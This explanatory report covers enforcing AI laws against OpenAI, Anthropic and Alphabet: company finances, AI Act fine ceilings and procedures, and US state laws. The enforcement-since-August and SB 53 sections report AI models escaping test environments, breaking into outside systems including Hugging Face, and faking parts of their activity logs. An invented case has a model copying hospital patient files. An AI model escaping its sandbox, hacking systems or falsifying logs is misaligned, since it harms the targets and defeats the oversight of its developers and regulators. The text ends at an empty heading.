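# Enforcing AI laws against frontier AI companies: penalties and regulators' capacity

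## How large are frontier AI companies, and what does it take to enforce a law against them?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses build into their own products. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Over the past few years, the European Union, several US states and a few other countries have passed laws that give these companies duties such as assessing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents to the authorities. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies under the AI Act, passed in 2024. In the US states, this work falls mostly to attorneys general, the states' chief law officers. Enforcement tools range from a letter demanding documents to a fine or an order to take a product off the market.

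Whether those tools can change what the companies do depends partly on how large the companies are, which is harder to determine than it seems. It also depends on how many steps have to succeed between passing a law and collecting a fine.

### The companies in figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the youngest of the three. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It had to publish a prospectus to list its shares, so its accounts are now fairly open. The figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the prospectus.

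OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and publishes much less. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported its 2025 results from audited documents that the Financial Times also verified. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) summarizes the accounts. The only information for 2026 comes from statements to investors and reporters, covered in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report.

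Alphabet, Google's parent, is different because most of its money comes from older businesses. Search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion of its $127.58 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet's market value in the table is from finanzen.at's *NASDAQ Composite Index-Wert Alphabet A (ex Google)-Aktie* (2026), and its commitments are from Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026).

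| | Market value or latest valuation | 2025 revenue | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Cash | Computing commitments | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion (close of first trading day, 19 November 2026) | $4.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments (30 September 2026, before the share sale) | $895.4 billion, running to 2045 (prospectus of 2 November 2026) | The Business Times; Sacra |
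| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (latest funding round, reported December 2026) | $13.1 billion | $10 billion | More than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" (30 September 2026) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (reported December 2026) | Hindustan Times; Jacobs; The Straits Times |
| Alphabet | $3.61 trillion (2 December 2026) | About $400 billion | $127.6 billion | Free cash flow of −$9.1 billion (July–September 2026) | $811 billion, including electricity, inventory and content licences (30 June 2026) | finanzen.at; Asianet Newsable; Investor.bg |

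Some of the figures in the table are not directly comparable. Alphabet's 2025 revenue is a rounded estimate based on its third-quarter revenue of $102.35 billion. For cash, the table gives Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, because its bank balance is a poor guide to what it could pay. In the third quarter alone, it issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares. OpenAI's phrase "on its balance sheet" may cover more than cash. The commitments also run over different periods. Only about half of Anthropic's total, $447.5 billion, falls before 2031, so OpenAI has larger commitments over the rest of this decade.

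### Valuation, revenue, profit and cash

A $500 million fine is trivial by some of these measures and serious by others, so it matters which one a lawmaker or commentator uses.

Valuation is the price of the whole company. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares; for a private one, it is the price implied by what the latest investors paid. At the same offer price of $83 a share, A News (2026) valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion and the Business Times at $1.5 trillion, presumably because they counted the shares differently. A valuation is also a guess about future profits, and it moves with investors' mood. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path* (2026). The fall took roughly $420 billion off the company's market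 value in six days, but nobody received that money, and a regulator could not have collected any of it.

A high valuation does make a fine easier to pay, because the company can raise cash by selling a small stake. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, new shares worth 1% of Anthropic would bring in about $17.5 billion.

European laws call a company's total revenue from sales in a financial year its worldwide annual turnover, and they usually set their highest fines as a percentage of it. The AI Act, for example, caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Turnover suits this purpose because auditors check it and even unprofitable companies have it. But it covers a past year, so it lags behind when a company's revenue is growing quickly. AI companies prefer to cite run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic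 (2026) put its own run rate above $47 billion in May, and Sacra estimates that it had reached $80 billion by the end of October, about 17 times Anthropic's turnover in 2025.

Delay can raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company if the law bases it on revenue in the last completed financial year before the decision, although delay usually favours the company. Under such a law, a regulator that fined Anthropic in December 2026 would calculate the maximum from its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. If the regulator waited until January 2027, it would use 2026 revenue, which would be at least the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of that year.

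Run-rate figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic calculate them differently. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. According to Business Today (2026), investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI arrived at $70 billion for September, while the actual figure under OpenAI's own method was about $50 billion.

Audited revenue, too, depends on how a company books sales made through cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. The AI company can book $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost (accountants call this acting as principal), or it can book $80 as revenue (acting as agent). In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the US securities regulator to examine this choice closely in Anthropic's accounts. If the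 maximum fine is a percentage of turnover, booking $80 instead of $100 lowers it by a fifth, though the company ends up with the same money either way.

In 2025 OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, more than its entire revenue, and its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, was $20.92 billion. Investors still value the company at over a trillion dollars because they expect profits in later years, perhaps wrongly, and regard much of today's spending as necessary to earn them.

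Net losses are even more misleading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of its financing agreements. These were mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the value of what it owes the noteholders also rises, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss in the same period was only $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. A fine set as a share of profit would have been zero, even though the company had $131.9 billion on hand.

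Companies pay fines out of cash, and all three have enough to survive a very large one. But they also need that cash for other spending. $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. A fine of a few billion dollars would leave less money for computing capacity, which is what these companies want most. That seems a better way to picture the fine's effect than comparing it with a trillion-dollar valuation.

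### From a duty to a payment

Six things have to happen before a law costs a company anything.

The first is a duty that covers the company and the conduct in question, worded precisely enough for a judge to tell whether the company has breached it. A duty to publish a safety plan is easier to check than a duty to keep risks acceptably low, because there is much more room to dispute what counts as acceptable.

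Regulators also have to detect violations. Much of the evidence about an AI model is in internal test results and computer logs, which are harder for outsiders to see than a factory polluting a river. Regulators therefore rely on the company's own reports, employees who come forward, outside researchers and accidents too public to hide.

A regulator investigates to find proof of a suspected violation. The investigation usually starts with a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, and may go on to interviews and inspections. The regulator needs people who can understand the material it receives.

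If the evidence holds up, the regulator sets out the breach, hears the company's defence and chooses a sanction. The law sets only the maximum fine; the actual amount depends on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated. In many US states the attorney general cannot impose a fine and has to ask a court for one.

The company can then appeal, which often takes years, and in some systems it can put off payment in the meantime. It may still record the fine in its accounts long before the case ends or it pays, because the charge reflects what it expects to owe. When the European Commission fined Google in the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet (2025) booked a $3.5 billion charge that quarter. Operating income grew 9% with the charge and would have grown 22% without it.

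Last comes payment or compliance. The two are separate, since a company can pay for an old breach and carry on as before.

An invented case shows how much enforcement depends on each step. Northlight, an AI company, has a turnover of $20 billion. The law where it operates requires it to report any serious incident within 15 days and caps penalties at 3% of turnover, or $600 million. During a test, one of Northlight's models copies patient files from a hospital's server, and the company tells no one.

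Even with a maximum fine of $600 million, enforcement against Northlight could fail in several ways. The law might define a serious incident as one that causes death or major damage, and Northlight's lawyers might conclude that copying files does neither. If the definition does cover it, the only evidence might be a log that four employees have read. If one of them tips off the regulator, it could ask for the logs and receive two million lines, with only two engineers to read them, both busy with another case. With ten engineers, it might prove the breach but settle for $5 million because this is a first offence. If it instead imposed a $400 million fine, a court might cancel it five years later because the regulator never showed Northlight a key document. Even if the court upheld the fine and Northlight paid, the company might go on hiding incidents because nobody was checking for new ones.

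If each of the five steps that follow the duty succeeds four times out of five, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three. This estimate is rough because it treats the steps as independent, and real steps aren't (good engineers help with both detection and investigation). Still, it suggests that lawmakers who double the maximum penalty and change nothing else may get much less than they hoped for.

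### Fines, orders, inspections and damages

A fine is money that a company pays to the state for a past breach. A periodic penalty is a fine that grows each day until the company complies, which gives it a reason to end an ongoing breach.

A corrective order is a legal instruction to change, restrict or withdraw a product. Its cost is whatever the company loses by obeying, not an amount set by statute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, so a worldwide 30-day halt to its sales would cost it around $5.5 billion in revenue. An order from one state or from the EU would affect only part of that. During a halt, Anthropic would still have to pay for its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total more than $250 billion and are owed "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in the blog thezvi's reading of the October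 prospectus. Large fixed commitments make a company more sensitive to an interruption in sales than its cash holdings would suggest.

Inspections let a regulator enter offices, examine records or, with AI companies, test a model directly. They are part of the investigation more than a punishment, and they are useful because they support the other sanctions. A regulator that can look for itself depends less on the company's own account.

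Damages are money that a court orders a company to pay to the people it has harmed. The victims bring the case, so it can go ahead even if the regulator lacks the staff or interest to act, and the amount depends on the size of the harm rather than a percentage set by statute. The victims have to prove that the company caused the harm, which may be difficult when thousands of customers use the same model in their own products. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company would then have to pay from its own cash, probably just as its share price was collapsing and it could no longer raise more. Any harm beyond what it could pay for would cost it nothing extra, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

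## What can the European Union do to a company that breaks the AI Act?

A frontier AI company usually has two roles under the AI Act. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of both the general-purpose AI models it trains and ChatGPT, which is an AI system, the Act's term for a finished product. The fines and the regulator's powers differ between the two roles. OpenAI could face a penalty that grows each day for a breach involving ChatGPT, but only a one-off fine for a breach involving the model inside it.

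The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing some duties and giving the AI Office much stronger powers over products. The Commission publishes the amended Act online, with a page for each article. The most important articles for model providers are *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, on investigations and corrective orders, and *Article 101*, on fines.

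### Fines for products and fines for models

Article 99 covers products and sets three levels of fines, according to a summary by the compliance site Sorena. The highest level, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, is for practices that the Act bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, under the Digital Omnibus, the bans have covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose chatbot or image generator can fall under this ban even if nobody designed it to produce such material, as long as the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This ban is probably the most realistic way for a frontier AI company to face a fine of up to 7%.

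The middle level, 3% or €15 million, applies to breaches of duty by businesses that make, import, distribute or use AI systems and by the bodies that certify those systems. Many of these duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and the Digital Omnibus postponed those to December 2027 or August 2028. Giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries the lowest ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million. Each ceiling is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

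Article 101 covers general-purpose models, and only the Commission can impose fines under it. These fines have a single ceiling, again 3% of turnover or €15 million. Both articles use turnover from the preceding financial year, so the ceilings in the table are based on the companies' 2025 revenue.

| Ceiling | Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% or €35 million | Selling or using a banned AI system | $322 million | $917 million | $28 billion |
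| 3% or €15 million | Breaking most other duties, for a model or a product | $138 million | $393 million | $12 billion |
| 1% or €7.5 million | Giving false or incomplete information about a product | $46 million | $131 million | $4 billion |

The fixed amounts are irrelevant to companies of this size. If the Commission waited until 2027 to fine Anthropic, it would use 2026 turnover, and the maximum fine under Article 101 would rise from $138 million to at least $996 million. This assumes that the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

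The 3% ceiling in Article 101 applies when a model provider fails to answer a request for information, answers misleadingly or refuses access to its model. The Digital Omnibus left the article unchanged. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access. That figure probably comes from Article 99, where it applies to products.

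Under the product rules as written, a company faces a higher maximum fine for defying a binding demand for information about its app (3%) than for sending a misleading answer (1%).

The Commission can fine a model provider only if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that skipped a required safety test to meet a launch date would clearly meet that standard. A company that tested carefully and still missed a dangerous ability might not, and it and the Commission could argue at length over how much care was enough, because nobody has much experience testing models this capable.

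The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and on what is proportionate and appropriate. Article 101 has no formula for calculating a fine from these factors, but it requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This gives the Commission some basis for fining a rich company more than a poor one for the same breach.

### From a letter to a withdrawal order

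An investigation normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines. The company must answer, and though its lawyers can write the reply, the company remains responsible if the reply is false or incomplete.

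If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can bring in outside experts to do the testing.

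The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for using this power. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask to use the company's own servers and to have every level of access that employees have. It can make the company switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators did, because a company that could read them would learn which dangers the regulator was looking for and might fix only those.

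Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these orders requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with them.

Article 93 leaves a gap in the Commission's power to order compliance. It refers to Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU, but not to Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To order a company to reduce such a risk, the Commission first has to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a breach of Article 55 without an evaluation. The only stated condition for ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model is that the order be "necessary and appropriate", but a company facing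 one would surely argue that the stricter test applies there too.

The Commission can also close a case by making a company's offer to take particular safety measures legally binding. The provider of a model with systemic risk can make such an offer during a structured dialogue, a formal conversation between the company and the AI Office. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. Accepting commitments is quicker than imposing a fine and may do more for safety, though it produces no ruling on what the law requires. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

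Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period stops running while a court considers the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

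In an emergency, the Commission can skip these steps and issue an interim order that keeps a model off the market before it has opened proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence must at first sight point to a breach. This is the fastest and most expensive thing the Commission can do to a frontier AI company, but it may also be the easiest to challenge. The power comes from the implementing regulation, which under the Act was meant to contain only "detailed arrangements" and safeguards for proceedings. An order that blocks a product appears to go further than that. Article 101 also has no separate fine for ignoring an interim order.

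### What the Code of Practice changes

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

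The duties are the same whether or not a company signs the Code. A company that signs can point to the Code to show how it complies, while one that doesn't must show this some other way. But following the Code creates no presumption of conformity, as the Digital Omnibus confirms. This means regulators don't have to treat a company that follows the Code as compliant until they prove otherwise, and the Commission can still find a breach.

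The main benefit of signing is easier dealings with the regulator. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signing would therefore help a company whose engineers would otherwise spend weeks on replies.

Signing the Code can also affect a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that mostly kept its commitments would ask for a reduction. The Commission could also treat a breach as more serious because the company had broken a written commitment.

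### The AI Office's powers over products

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on products, but the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all such systems. Exceptions include uses in critical infrastructure, courts, policing and banking, which other authorities already supervise. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

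The AI Office has powers over AI products that it lacks over models. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. Some countries require a judge's permission first. Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their work in San Francisco, where EU officials can't enter their offices, so the power to order remote access and to make a company preserve its data may be more useful. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

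The largest addition is the periodic penalty, which the AI Office can impose on a company that ignores a demand for information, resists an inspection, breaks a binding commitment or fails to carry out a corrective order. The limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day of delay. If this means 5% of average daily turnover, the limit is about $630,000 a day for Anthropic, $1.8 million for OpenAI and $55 million for Alphabet, based on 2025 revenue. The wording could also mean 5% of annual turnover for each day, but this is less likely because penalties must be proportionate and these would equal a full year's turnover after 20 days. On the likelier reading, periodic penalties at the limit would exceed a fine of 3% of annual turnover after about seven months.

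The new power covers only AI systems, not models. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in the sentence on how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its time limits, but neither text lets the Commission impose one on a model provider. If a company refused to withdraw a model, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of turnover but would then have to start again. It might do better to open a second case about the app built on the model, if the app breached some duty of its own.

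ChatGPT also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission has designated it a very large service, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have the heaviest duties under the law. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, twice the percentage in Article 101 of the AI Act. That would be $786 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

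The designation affects ChatGPT as a service more than the models that OpenAI tests in its laboratories. Officials examining ChatGPT are supposed to start with the risk assessments, safety measures and audits that the Digital Services Act requires, and then consider whether the AI Act adds anything. If both laws punish the same conduct, officials also have to keep the total penalty proportionate, so OpenAI is unlikely to face fines of both 3% and 6% for one mistake. The overlap also restricts the regulator, because under the Digital Omnibus officials can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees.

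### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that enforcement for models already on sale before August 2025 begins only in August 2027. Because frontier AI companies replace their models often, this delay now protects mostly old ones.

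The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one group of letters, the AI Office asked about safety: how companies protect their models, whether outside experts test them and how companies monitor the models after release. It sent another group to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

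Accounts differ slightly on the number of companies that received letters. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave figures of about 10 companies on safety and about 20 on copyright in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit better with the Commission's total of more than 30, reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). She also said the letters came with guidance on how outside testing should work, so they were partly a way to tell companies what the AI Office expects.

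By then, AI models breaking into outside systems had become a more urgent subject. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. A testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

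On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She later told reporters in Lisbon that a second round of questions, specifically about the break-ins, had gone out on Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the companies in October. Virkkunen is the better authority on her own department's letters, although the Commission may also have contacted the companies informally before 6 November.

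The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give her an overall picture. She had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which is a problem for any system that relies on companies to report.

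OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, a step that could anger Washington. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some outlets had announced an investigation in November, but they were describing these requests.

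Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can demand information and evaluate models without opening formal proceedings. Opening them mainly signals that the Commission is considering a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Any fine over the break-ins would depend on the unsettled question of whether the Act covers what models do during testing, because the models were being tested when they attacked outside systems. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's analysis, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Some lawyers conclude that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

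A Commission official quoted in the same article agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said that the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

This is appealing because the exemption lets companies experiment in private, and an experiment that breaks into someone else's computers is no longer private. But the wording of Article 2(8) makes it difficult, because the exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and a model that escapes has caused harm without the company supplying it to anyone. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and an accident doesn't fit it well.

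The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly describe the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company broke the law before the escape, by failing to foresee what its model might do or to secure the test environment. According to the legal publisher Lexis+, the Commission also accepts in a question-and-answer document that some duties on model providers concern the development stage.

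The companies could reply that Article 55 applies to providers, and that a company does not legally become a model's provider until the model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models, but the duties apply to each model separately. If the companies are right, one of them could run a very dangerous model in its laboratory for months without any duty under the Act to assess it.

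Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the exemption wouldn't apply, because the test did not come before release. The answer is less clear if the model was unreleased but the company already used it for ordinary internal work. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, even internal deployment, but acknowledges that how it applies to general-purpose models remains uncertain. The companies would have their strongest defence if nobody had used the model outside a test.

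## What penalties do US states and other governments have?

Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier AI companies. California's law, which the other two draw on, has no general exemption for testing like the one that complicates a case under the AI Act. It covers risks from developing a model, using it inside the company and selling it. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and penalties in the other two states don't exceed $3 million. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws that apply to any business.

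### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

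A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report on each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents.

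The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its framework. The company decides what to promise in the framework. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called this a "light-touch" approach, because the bill set no standards for the plans and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

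New York's RAISE Act lists the same four violations (New York State Senate, *§ 1427. Violations*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a fifth, failing to have an independent audit each year from 2028, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) confirm the main penalties in the signed Illinois law, but the other Illinois details here come from the engrossed bill, an earlier text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

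| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Maximum for ten violations | $10 million | $28 million | $28 million |
| Daily penalty | None | $1,000 for not filing a disclosure | $1,000 for not filing a disclosure or not correcting a false one |
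| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |
| Express power to order a model withdrawn | None | None in the penalty section | None |

New York's daily penalty is from AI Law Wiki (2026).

SB 53 also gives some duties, such as reporting incidents, to smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore ignore those duties without facing a penalty under the Act.

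An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422. Violations* (2026), allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The new penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, but the attorney general might still obtain one under New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality by any business. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the lower figures to the governor and calls the stakes "modest".

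Illinois comes closest to having the power to keep a model off the market. Under the engrossed bill, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the state can't refuse it on safety grounds. The stated penalty for not complying is the unpaid fee plus $1,000 a day, and Anthropic took in $1,000 about every half second in the third quarter of 2026.

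### What counts as one violation?

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so the total depends largely on how many violations a court finds. The law doesn't specify how to count them. Every new model needs its own report, and summaries of internal risk are normally due every three months, so a company that stopped sending documents could commit several violations in a year. Hiding one incident would probably be a single violation, however long the company hid it.

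A neighbouring chapter of California's code regulates the labelling of AI-generated content. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* shows that the chapter sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation but counts each day as a new violation. After 200 days, the total passes SB 53's $1 million. A company accused under SB 53 could argue that the legislature knew how to write a daily penalty and chose not to include one in that law.

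The table is based on the assumption that if a company commits ten violations before anyone sues it, nine of them are "subsequent" and carry the higher maximum in New York and Illinois. A court might instead reserve the higher maximum for companies that offend again after losing a first case. The limit for those ten violations would then be $10 million in all three states.

### Why a fixed amount shrinks as a company grows

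A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in these laws, takes about 17 and a half hours to bring in $1 million. Anthropic took just under two hours in 2025 and about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum penalty did not change over that period, and SB 53 does not adjust it for inflation.

Under the AI Act's 3% ceiling, by contrast, the maximum fine rises with turnover. To match that maximum for Anthropic, California's attorney general would have to prove 138 separate violations of SB 53 in 2026 and at least 996 in 2027.

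Fixed penalties are easy to understand, and they avoid arguments over whether a company should count sales through a cloud provider in full. But they hurt small companies more than large ones, which is odd in laws written for the largest developers.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties for certain harmful violations of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. Maximum penalties would therefore have risen as models became more expensive to train. Training costs are also a more useful base than turnover when a company spends heavily on a dangerous model before it sells anything.

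### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its own framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

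OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show this ability in its tests. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

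The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would enforce the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have brought a case over the model since. The dispute points to a weakness in the law's design. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to make those promises vague. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

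OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is a closer fit, because the research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reported. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. California could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit faked logs, but it would be difficult to base a first case on that argument, and the penalty would be at most $1 million.

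### California's suit against OpenAI

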